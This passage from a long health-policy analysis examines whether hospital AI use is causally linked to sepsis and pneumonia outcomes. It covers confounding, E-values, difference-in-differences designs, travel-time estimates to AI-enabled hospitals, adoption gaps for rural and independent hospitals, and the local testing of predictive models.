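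The survey could help researchers separate the two, because 97% of enrolled hospitals completed it, a far higher share than answer the AHA's questions about AI. Hospitals can already look up their own programme scores. If the CDC gave researchers every hospital's score, researchers could add the scores to the comparison and see how much of the sepsis link remains. The answers are self-reported and somewhat generous. Although 72% of hospitals said their sepsis programme had sufficient resources, including support with data and technology, fewer than half as many had continuing support from trained staff.

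The 6,166-hospital analysis linked workflow AI with both sepsis and pneumonia outcomes. A sepsis programme alone may not explain both links, because it should do less for pneumonia patients. Good management in general is harder to rule out, because it would improve both outcomes.

AI may also depend on good management to work. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health found that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely both to have AI models and to evaluate them. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that most hospitals tested predictive models for accuracy and bias in 2024, but fewer tested all or most of their models. If AI helps only where staff check it and fix its faults, the link between AI and patient outcomes could be causal, but a badly run hospital would still gain nothing from buying the software.

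### Timing

The AI answers probably come from the 2024 survey. SEP-1 scores normally cover one year of patients, while the pneumonia death rate normally pools three. Suppose the researchers used the scores that CMS published in mid-2025. These covered sepsis patients from October 2023 to September 2024 and pneumonia patients from July 2021 to June 2024. Three hospitals could all truthfully answer "yes" for 2024 and have had the tool for very different parts of those periods:

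| Month the hospital started using the tool | Sepsis period with the tool | Pneumonia period with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 12 of 12 months | 30 of 36 months |
| January 2024 | 9 of 12 months | 6 of 36 months |
| July 2024 | 3 of 12 months | None |

In the second hospital, a tool that lowered the true death rate by one percentage point would lower the three-year average by only 0.17 points. If the hospital had 300 pneumonia patients, CMS's adjustment towards the national average would cut that to about 0.08 points. A clear link between AI use and pneumonia deaths would therefore be hard to attribute to recent purchases. The link would be more believable if most of the hospitals had used the tool for years, or if the researchers used scores published in 2026, which would give the second hospital 18 months with the tool instead of six.

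Other national studies vary in the timing of their data. The study of nurse staffing used survey answers, SEP-1 scores and patient records all from 2018. *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* paired the 2023 survey with CMS measures from 2023 to 2025, which is a better order for studying AI because the survey comes first.

Matching the data by calendar year also doesn't show whether the software came before the outcomes. Hospitals filled in the 2025 IT survey between April and October, so a hospital that answered in October could be reporting software it installed in September, after most of that year's patients had been discharged.

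Researchers can test whether hospitals that reported AI in 2024 already had better results in 2019, before most of them are likely to have used these tools. If those hospitals' sepsis bundle completion rate was four percentage points higher than that of the others in 2019 and five points higher in 2024, AI could account for about one point of the 2024 gap. Researchers could also limit the AI group to hospitals that had reported the same use in the 2022 survey. That group would be much smaller, but those hospitals would have had the tool during most of the period the scores cover.

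### Chance findings

Liu's version of the 2024 grid has 14 uses of AI, and the five older workflow items bring the total to 19. Testing each use against five outcomes would take 95 comparisons, not counting robotics. In 100 independent tests of links that do not exist, about five will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The number of positive results matters as much as the results themselves. If a study tested 100 links and none were real, about five would still appear significant by chance. Ten or more would appear in only about 3% of such studies, and thirty would almost never appear.

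The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.0005. This protects well against false positives but misses many real effects, so some researchers, including Johnson, prefer q-values.

Chance alone would probably not produce several links in AI's favour and none against it, because about half of all false positives should make AI look harmful. But the workflow uses tend to occur in the same hospitals, so the links are not independent. If hospitals that use AI for scheduling had good sepsis outcomes one year by chance, many of the hospitals that use it to forecast staffing would have had them too, and the same luck could produce two favourable links.

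Correcting for many tests also does not remove confounding. Suppose 900 hospitals have a capability and 2,100 do not, and their SEP-1 scores have the standard deviation of 19 points that Kempker and colleagues cite. A gap of about 1.5 points would then be significant at the 5% level, and a gap of about 2.6 points would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests. The 2.9-point gap that stronger sepsis programmes might produce would exceed both thresholds.

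### What the robotics results can show

News-Medical does not name the procedures behind the narrower links for robotics. A surgical robot would most plausibly affect the outcomes of operations surgeons use it for, such as complications from prostate removal.

Comparing pneumonia deaths in hospitals with and without surgical robots could help test whether wealth explains the AI results. Surgical robots can cost more than a million dollars, so hospitals that own them tend to be well off. If wealth alone explained why hospitals with workflow AI had fewer pneumonia deaths, hospitals with robots should have fewer too. A robot cannot treat pneumonia, so a link between the two would have to come from something else about the hospital. Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a negative control. If it showed a difference close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, wealth would be a less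 likely explanation for the AI result.

One objection is that robots and AI may divide hospitals at different levels of wealth. Suppose there are three equal groups of hospitals, and the death rate for pneumonia patients is 16% in the poorest and middle groups and 15% in the richest. If the middle and richest groups have robots but only the richest has workflow AI, the death rate averages 15.5% at hospitals with robots and 16% at those without. It averages 15% at hospitals with AI and 16% at those without. Wealth causes both gaps, but the AI gap is twice as large, so a study might easily detect it and miss the robot gap. Robots do seem to be more widespread than AI. In Johnson's data, about 84% of the population lived within 30 minutes of a hospital with robotics, compared with about 71% for AI.

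Hospitals also buy the two technologies for different reasons. A robot helps a hospital attract surgeons and patients who want a particular operation, while managers buy workflow AI to run the wards better. A hospital could be rich enough to buy a robot and still be badly organised. The robotics comparison is therefore a fairly good test of whether wealth explains the results, but it barely tests whether management or digital skill does.

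The county evidence supports the defence less well. Johnson linked robotics with fewer premature deaths from all causes, a result far too broad for surgical robots to have produced. In those data, robotics looks like a marker of places with better health care or healthier residents. The survey categories may also overlap, because the 2024 grid lists robot-assisted surgery among its clinical uses of AI. If the analysis counted the same machine as both AI and robotics at some hospitals, the comparison would separate the two less clearly. On balance, the narrow robotics results are modest evidence that wealth is not the whole explanation.

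### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to explain a link. The usual tool is the E-value. It starts from a risk ratio (RR), which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. If 15.2% of pneumonia patients die in hospitals with AI and 16% die elsewhere, the risk ratio is 0.95. For a ratio above 1,

*E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))*

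For a ratio below 1, the researcher first takes the inverse. The inverse of 0.95 is about 1.053, and 1.053 + √(1.053 × 0.053) is about 1.29.

A hidden factor could explain the whole link if, after the study's adjustments, it were associated with both AI use and death by a risk ratio of 1.29 each. Suppose every hospital without AI is badly managed, compared with 78% of those with it, so that bad management is 1.29 times as common in hospitals without AI. If patients in badly managed hospitals are also 1.29 times as likely to die, AI will appear to cut deaths by 5% even if it has no effect. If both associations were weaker, the hidden factor could explain only part of the link.

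News-Medical gives no effect size to put into the formula, but modest differences all produce low values:

| Hypothetical result | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths of 15.7% with AI and 16% without | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Pneumonia deaths of 15.2% with AI and 16% without | 0.95 | 1.29 |
| Sepsis bundle completed for 51% with AI and 49% without | 1.04 | 1.25 |

Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. If the interval around 0.95 ran from 0.91 to 0.99, that E-value would be only 1.11. A factor of that strength could make the interval include no difference.

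A factor closely tied to AI use needs only a weak link with death to explain the results. About 84% of hospitals with predictive AI belonged to systems in 2024, compared with about 34% of those without it (calculated from the 86% and 37% above and the overall adoption rate of 71%). An unmeasured strength, such as good management, could be spread just as unevenly. If 15% of pneumonia patients died at hospitals with that strength and 16.6% died at hospitals without it, AI would appear to lower deaths by 5% even if it had no effect. A 1.6-point gap between well-run and badly run hospitals is plausible.

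Adjusting for size, spending and system membership also removes part of the difference in management, because well-run hospitals tend to share those traits, so only the remaining difference can bias the result. But several hidden factors can add up even if each is too weak to matter alone. An E-value also assumes that researchers know which hospitals have AI, which is doubtful when half of them leave the questions blank. With an E-value of 1.29, the link could still be real, but it is fragile enough to need support from a study with a better design.

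### Designs that would tell more

Researchers can remove many hidden differences by following the same hospitals over time. In a difference-in-differences study they compare the change at hospitals that adopted a technology with the change at hospitals that did not. Here is a made-up case for SEP-1 completion:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopted AI | 62% | 68% | +6 points |
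| Hospitals that did not | 55% | 59% | +4 points |

In a comparison of the "after" scores alone, AI would appear to add nine points, but the difference-in-differences estimate is two. Lasting advantages, such as wealth or a good reputation with nurses, raise a hospital's score in both periods, so they cancel out of that estimate.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. This assumption could easily fail for sepsis, because hospitals are improving their sepsis programmes anyway. In the CDC survey, the share of hospitals with systems to deliver antibiotics promptly rose from 72% to 76% between 2024 and 2025. If the hospitals that adopted AI made most of those improvements, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of the improvements.

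Several years of earlier data help reveal whether a trend began before the change being studied. Rhee and colleagues followed hospitals for two years before and two years after CMS introduced SEP-1, and found that broad-spectrum antibiotic use was already rising and continued to rise. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the increase would have looked like a success for the measure.

A staggered rollout, in which hospitals start at different times, is another safeguard, because hospitals still waiting for the technology can serve as the comparison group. They should resemble the early starters more closely than hospitals that never buy it, because they have chosen the same product or belong to the same organisation. IntuitionLabs, an AI company, describes a staggered rollout of an early-warning system at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. The system was associated with 16% lower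 mortality in the 30 days after an alert, or an estimated 520 fewer deaths a year. The E-value for a 16% reduction is about 1.67, so a hidden factor would have to be considerably stronger to explain it than to explain a 5% reduction. But the system is predictive AI, so the result is little evidence that scheduling software improves patient outcomes.

When hospitals adopt a tool in different years, comparing new adopters with earlier ones can hide its effect. If a tool adds two points to SEP-1 completion in its first year and another two in its second, a hospital in its first year and one in its second both improve by two points, and the tool appears to have no effect. *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan* separates hospitals into previous adopters, new adopters and non-adopters, so previous adopters can be left out of the comparison group. That study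 counts prostate operations from 2016 to 2023 and does not measure patients' health, but the same grouping would suit workflow AI. Researchers could form the three groups from the AHA surveys for 2022, 2023 and 2024, as long as they use questions that stayed the same and hospitals that answered every year.

A study described as difference-in-differences doesn't necessarily rule out other explanations. *The Impact of Surgical Robotics on Surgical Risk and Uncertainty* (2026) covers more than 4,000 Chinese hospitals from 2007 to 2022 and reports lower mortality after hospitals began using surgical robots. Its difference-in-differences term multiplies the share of operations done by robot by an indicator that equals 1 whenever that share is above zero. That product always equals the share, so the term adds nothing to an ordinary regression that compares each hospital with itself over time. In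 the paper's table for that regression, mortality is higher when the robotic share is higher, which is the opposite of the conclusion in the text.

Random assignment deals with hidden factors more directly, because it spreads good management and strong sepsis programmes across both groups by chance. The chart-review trial at UCSD randomised physicians, but scheduling software affects a whole ward or hospital, so a trial of workflow AI should randomise hospitals. Gohil, Hayden and colleagues showed that this is feasible by randomising 59 US community hospitals to test prompts that estimated a pneumonia patient's risk of drug-resistant infection while a doctor was ordering antibiotics. A health system that plans to install scheduling software everywhere could also draw lots to decide which hospitals get it first, and use those still waiting as a fair comparison.

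A trial should count deaths as well as whether staff completed the recommended care. Medicom (2023), a publisher of medical conference reports, describes a trial of automated real-time feedback on early sepsis care. Staff appeared to follow the guidelines more often, but the groups did not differ significantly in deaths by day 28, intensive care admissions or mechanical ventilation. Many patients stopped antibiotics early or had negative cultures, so some of the extra treatment probably went to people who did not need it.

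Detecting an effect on deaths would require a much larger trial. Suppose each hospital has 300 pneumonia patients, an average of 16% die, and hospitals' true death rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points. A trial with 59 hospitals would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate of about two points, which is more than scheduling software is likely to achieve. Detecting a one-point fall would take roughly 260 hospitals, or somewhat fewer if researchers accounted for each hospital's earlier death rate. No US health system is that large, so several would have to take part.

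## Who lives far from an AI-enabled hospital?

The 6,166-hospital analysis found that 114.6 million people lived more than 30 minutes from an AI-enabled hospital, which matters if workflow AI helps patients. They make up about 34% of the US population, assuming a total of roughly 340 million, but News-Medical does not give the total the researchers used. It also doesn't name the worst-served regions or compare the figure with an earlier year.

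*AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals* found that AI use clusters geographically, and Johnson recommends directing the technology towards rural "cold spots". Clustering lengthens journeys to an AI-enabled hospital, because where one hospital lacks AI, the next nearest probably lacks it too.

### From population points to travel times

Studies of this kind usually follow the same steps:

1. Divide the country into small areas, such as zip codes or census tracts, and look up how many people live in each.
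2. Choose one point in each area, usually its centre, and treat all the residents as living there.
3. Mark every hospital on the map and record whether it has AI.
4. Estimate the time from each point to the AI-enabled hospitals around it, and keep the shortest.
5. Add up the residents of every area whose shortest time is over 30 minutes.

The driving times in step 4 are always estimates. Researchers can get them from mapping software that uses road data, or they can measure the straight-line distance and assume a speed. News-Medical doesn't specify which method the 6,166-hospital analysis used. *Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries After Cancer Surgery in Hospitals That Subsequently Closed*, a study of a different subject, used the road method. Its researchers calculated driving times from the centre of each patient's zip code to all hospitals that performed the surgery, and capped them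 at six hours.

How a study treats hospitals that left the AI questions blank can decide whether a whole town counts as far from an AI-enabled hospital. In a hypothetical town of 8,000 people, the small local hospital left those questions blank, and the nearest hospital that reported AI is in a city across a river.

| | Straight line | By road | Time by road at 50 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town hospital | 3 miles | 4 miles | 5 minutes |
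| City hospital with AI | 24 miles | 31 miles | 37 minutes |

The town is a 37-minute drive from the nearest hospital that reports using AI, so the national total includes all 8,000 residents. Applying the same speed to the straight-line distance would give 29 minutes and exclude them. Residents already have a hospital five minutes away, so reaching one that reports using AI adds 32 minutes. If the closer hospital uses AI but didn't report it, the added time is zero.

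Under the 30-minute limit, a suburb 31 minutes from an AI-enabled hospital also counts the same as a ranch three hours away. Some of the 114.6 million people probably live just beyond the limit, while others live too far away to practically use such a hospital.

### Far from AI or far from any hospital

Johnson estimated that about 71% of the population lived within 30 minutes of an AI-enabled hospital. That leaves about 99 million people farther away, some 16 million fewer than in the 6,166-hospital analysis. The two studies may have set different thresholds for counting a hospital as AI-enabled, or estimated travel differently. If Johnson, who worked with county data, also measured travel from county centres, the estimates would be crude in the West. San Bernardino County in California, for example, covers about 20,000 square miles, and most of its two million residents live in one corner.

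Johnson also reports that the worst-served tenth of the population would have to travel about 61 miles to an AI-enabled hospital, but only about 11 to the nearest hospital of any kind. At 50 mph, the trip would take 73 minutes instead of 13.

Because 84% of people lived within 30 minutes of a hospital with robotics, at most 16% lived farther than that from every hospital. But 29% lived more than 30 minutes from an AI-enabled hospital, so at least 13% of the population, or about 44 million people, had a hospital within 30 minutes but not an AI-enabled one. The true number is probably a good deal higher, since even the worst-served tenth were only 11 miles from a hospital. Most people who live far from an AI-enabled hospital seem to have a hospital nearby that doesn't use AI, or doesn't report using it.

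### How blank answers inflate the gap

A single blank answer can move a town across the 30-minute line. Take the earlier example, in which 60% of hospitals have AI and half of hospitals answer the survey, and suppose that neither AI use nor answering depends on what nearby hospitals do. If blanks count as "no", the share of people who appear to have no AI nearby depends on how many hospitals they live near:

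| Hospitals within 30 minutes | People with no AI nearby | People who appear to have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 16% | 49% |
| 3 | 6% | 34% |
| 5 | 1% | 17% |

If a share *a* of hospitals have AI and a share *r* answer the survey, the true chance that none of *k* nearby hospitals has AI is (1 − *a*)ᵏ, but the apparent chance is (1 − *a* × *r*)ᵏ.

In the row for three hospitals, about a third of people appear to lack a nearby AI-enabled hospital, but only 6% actually do. The apparent share is close to the one in the national analysis only because of the numbers chosen, but the example shows that missing answers alone could produce a gap that large. The distortion could be even greater than the table shows, because a hospital chain may answer for all its hospitals or for none. If either all three hospitals answered or none did, 53% of people would appear to lack a nearby AI-enabled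 hospital.

Ownership could also distort the regional picture. Only about a quarter of for-profit hospitals not owned by private equity firms answered the AI questions in 2024. A region where for-profit chains own most of the hospitals could therefore appear to lack AI-enabled hospitals even if it has them. Researchers could show how much this matters by calculating the number of people far from AI twice, counting every blank answer first as "no" and then as "yes". The true number would lie between the two results, provided the hospitals that did answer were accurate.

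### Which hospitals adopt AI

Rural hospitals adopt AI less often, and so do small and independent ones. The American Hospital Association gives the 2024 shares for predictive AI inside the electronic health record, and the IT survey a year earlier shows how they changed:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 48% | 56% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Critical access | 46% | 50% |
| Other than critical access | 74% | 80% |
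| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Part of a hospital system | 81% | 86% |

Adoption rose in every group, but the gaps persisted. The rural gap narrowed from 29 percentage points to 25, while the gap for critical access hospitals widened from 28 to 30. Changes this small could come from differences in which hospitals replied. Two years of adoption rates are also only indirect evidence about travel, since a rural hospital that adopts AI barely shortens anyone's journey if another AI-enabled hospital is already nearby.

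Critical access hospitals have an outsized effect on travel times. These are small hospitals that Medicare pays under special rules, and they are normally at least 35 miles from the next hospital, although some qualified under older exceptions. If the only hospital in a remote town has no AI, the town will almost always fall outside the 30-minute limit, because driving 35 miles in that time means averaging 70 mph.

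The 2025 survey helps explain the gaps. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* estimates how much each trait changes the probability that a hospital uses AI when the other traits are the same:

| Hospital trait | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a hospital system | +24.4 points | +16.3 points |
| Uses Epic's health record | +21.0 | +20.2 |
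| Has over 400 beds rather than under 100 | +13.8 | +8.6 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +12.9 | +10.6 |
| Critical access | −8.2 | −3.1 (unclear) |
| Area among the most deprived fifth | −6.0 | −5.5 |
| Urban | −0.2 (unclear) | −1.8 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero. For urban location and predictive AI, the interval runs from −4.1 to 3.7 points, so being in a city makes little difference by itself. Rural hospitals seem to lag because more of them are small, independent and short of money. A rural hospital that belongs to a large system and uses Epic is about as likely to have AI as a similar hospital in a city. This doesn't help someone whose local hospital is independent and uses another vendor, but it suggests that support should be based on a hospital's resources rather than its location.

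Hospitals in a hospital system can share technical staff as well as the cost of software. Among hospitals with predictive AI, those in systems were 43 percentage points more likely to have developed or modified some of it themselves. The health record vendor also matters, because a tool already built into the record takes less work to install. In 2024, 90% of hospitals using the market-leading record vendor had predictive AI, compared with 50% of those using other vendors. A hospital using another vendor may have to buy a separate product and pay someone to connect it.

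Exchange of records was the strongest predictor of AI use in the Hwang study, probably because a hospital that already shares records has had to organize its data and employ people who can connect systems, and AI requires both. None of these links is proof of causation. For example, large systems may prefer to buy hospitals that already have good technology, in which case an independent hospital would gain less by joining one than the 24 points suggest.

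Hospitals in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods adopt AI less often, according to the research review in *AI Adoption in US Cancer Centers*, and the gap is especially wide for workforce management, a type of workflow AI. The evidence on ownership is harder to interpret. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* found that only 8.6% of for-profit hospitals outside private equity had fully integrated AI for at least one use in the 2024 Annual Survey. In the 2025 IT survey, for-profit hospitals were about as likely as government ones to have some AI, other things being equal, but those that had it reported about four fewer uses.

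Generative AI may be narrowing the gap for remote hospitals. An AI scribe needs much less data from the health record than a sepsis model does, and critical access hospitals were not clearly behind in generative AI in 2025. A travel analysis that counted any type of AI would therefore probably show fewer people living far from an AI-enabled hospital in 2025 than in 2024. But a hospital could bring its whole town within the travel limit by buying a scribe, without changing how it schedules nurses or looks for sepsis.

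### Does living nearby help?

The 30-minute measure overstates access to AI-enabled hospitals in emergencies. People with sepsis or severe pneumonia usually go to the nearest emergency department, and few of them know which hospitals use AI. Someone with three hospitals within 30 minutes counts as having access even if only one is AI-enabled, but an ambulance may take that person to the closest hospital, which may not have AI.

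Driving farther to reach a hospital with AI would rarely make sense. In the hypothetical town, a patient with sepsis who bypassed the local hospital for one with AI would arrive 32 minutes later. In the earlier illustration, workflow AI prevented about one sepsis death per 1,000 patients. The longer drive would be worthwhile only if the delay caused fewer deaths than that, which is doubtful when treatment is urgent. The delay wouldn't lower the city hospital's SEP-1 score, because SEP-1 timing generally starts once staff there have recorded the signs of sepsis.

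Distance matters more when a small hospital stabilises a patient, then transfers them, or when patients have time to choose. *Navigating geographical disparities*, a study of travel to US maternity hospitals, notes that people may bypass the closest one for more comprehensive or better care. The closest hospital may also be in another state, where a patient's insurance does not apply. A better measure for workflow AI would be the share of each community's emergency patients who go to a hospital that uses it. Researchers could calculate this for older people from Medicare claims, which record where patients went.

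Patients who reach an AI-enabled hospital may still not benefit, because the hospital may use AI only for billing or lack the staff to act on alerts.

### Checking whether the tools work

A model can perform much worse in a new hospital than in its developer's tests, as the original Epic Sepsis Model did, so hospitals need to check their tools on their own patients. Those with the fewest resources do this least. The table shows, for hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, what share had tested their models, apparently meaning all or most of them:

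| | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Critical access | 59% | 47% |
| Other than critical access | 74% | 60% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% |

Testing for bias means checking whether a model makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others, for example by race.

These gaps add to the gaps in adoption. Only 37% of independent hospitals had predictive AI, and 41% of those had tested it for accuracy, so about 15% of independent hospitals had predictive AI that was largely tested. For hospitals in systems, the figure is about 65%. Hospitals in systems were a little over twice as likely as independent hospitals to have predictive AI, but more than four times as likely to have largely tested predictive AI. A map of hospitals with tested AI would show many more people living far from one than a map of hospitals with any predictive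 AI.

Hospitals may buy AI tools before they can test them. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that hospitals with weaker evaluation of predictive AI were more likely to be early adopters of generative AI. It suggests that vendors and money drive adoption more than the ability to check the tools does. Large organisations also have gaps in testing. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

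Small hospitals also treat too few patients to measure precisely how well a model works, and more money wouldn't change that. Suppose a critical access hospital sees 40 patients with sepsis in a year and its model flags 24 of them, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%, so the model could be missing anywhere from a quarter to more than half of the hospital's sepsis patients. At the same 60% rate, a hospital with 1,000 such patients would have an interval of 57% to 63%. Testing for bias is even harder because the hospital has to divide its 40 patients into smaller groups.

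### Proposals for support

The largest source of money is the Rural Health Transformation Program, a $50 billion federal fund that pays for many kinds of rural care as well as AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* suggests that the fund could help critical access and other rural hospitals build their capacity for AI, if the tools prove valuable. Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, report that the program is about to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, although patients are wary of them and there is little evidence that they improve access or health there. A hospital could spend the same money on nurses or on a sepsis coordinator, a position most hospitals lack.

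An Oklahoma researcher in Taylor (2026), *AI use is growing in healthcare*, argues for investment in hospitals that lack the funds to evaluate AI and introduce it safely. Funding evaluation would partly answer the objection about evidence, since hospitals would find out whether their tools work. It would also make each project more expensive, and rural hospitals may struggle to recruit people who can do the testing.

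Researchers at Johns Hopkins want Medicare to pay extra for AI for a limited time, according to HealthExec's *Johns Hopkins researchers*. If a tool proved effective in real use, Medicare would fold the extra payment into a bundled payment, a single sum for a whole course of care that is tied to results. The researchers criticise Medicare's coverage of AI so far as sporadic and warn that too much emphasis on imaging could discourage investment in decision support and remote monitoring.

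Payment by results suits large hospitals better than small ones. A small hospital's death rate depends so much on chance that a bonus based on it would mostly reward luck. Medicare also generally pays critical access hospitals according to their costs rather than a fixed price per case, so they would need separate rules. A payment that arrives after treatment doesn't help a hospital that can't afford the software.

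Technical standards could reduce the advantage of hospitals with the leading record system. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* argues that standard connections between programs would give outside developers better access to record data and give hospitals more products to choose from. Someone would still have to evaluate those products, which would take more work as their number grew.

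Poor internet access limits what remote services can do. *Artificial Intelligence in Rural Healthcare Delivery* (2025) estimates that 20% to 30% of rural residents lack reliable broadband, and calls for tools that work over slow connections, for instance through surveys or audio prompts. Such tools could reach people at home, however far they live from a hospital. They would do less for inpatients, for whom the hospital's own connection and staff matter more.

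Small hospitals could also test AI together. Twenty-five critical access hospitals with 40 sepsis patients each would have 1,000 in total, enough for the narrower range above, and could share the cost of one evaluation team. They would need to use the same model and record data the same way, which is difficult when they have different vendors. The model could also fail at one hospital even if the average result is good, so each site would still need someone to watch for missed cases.
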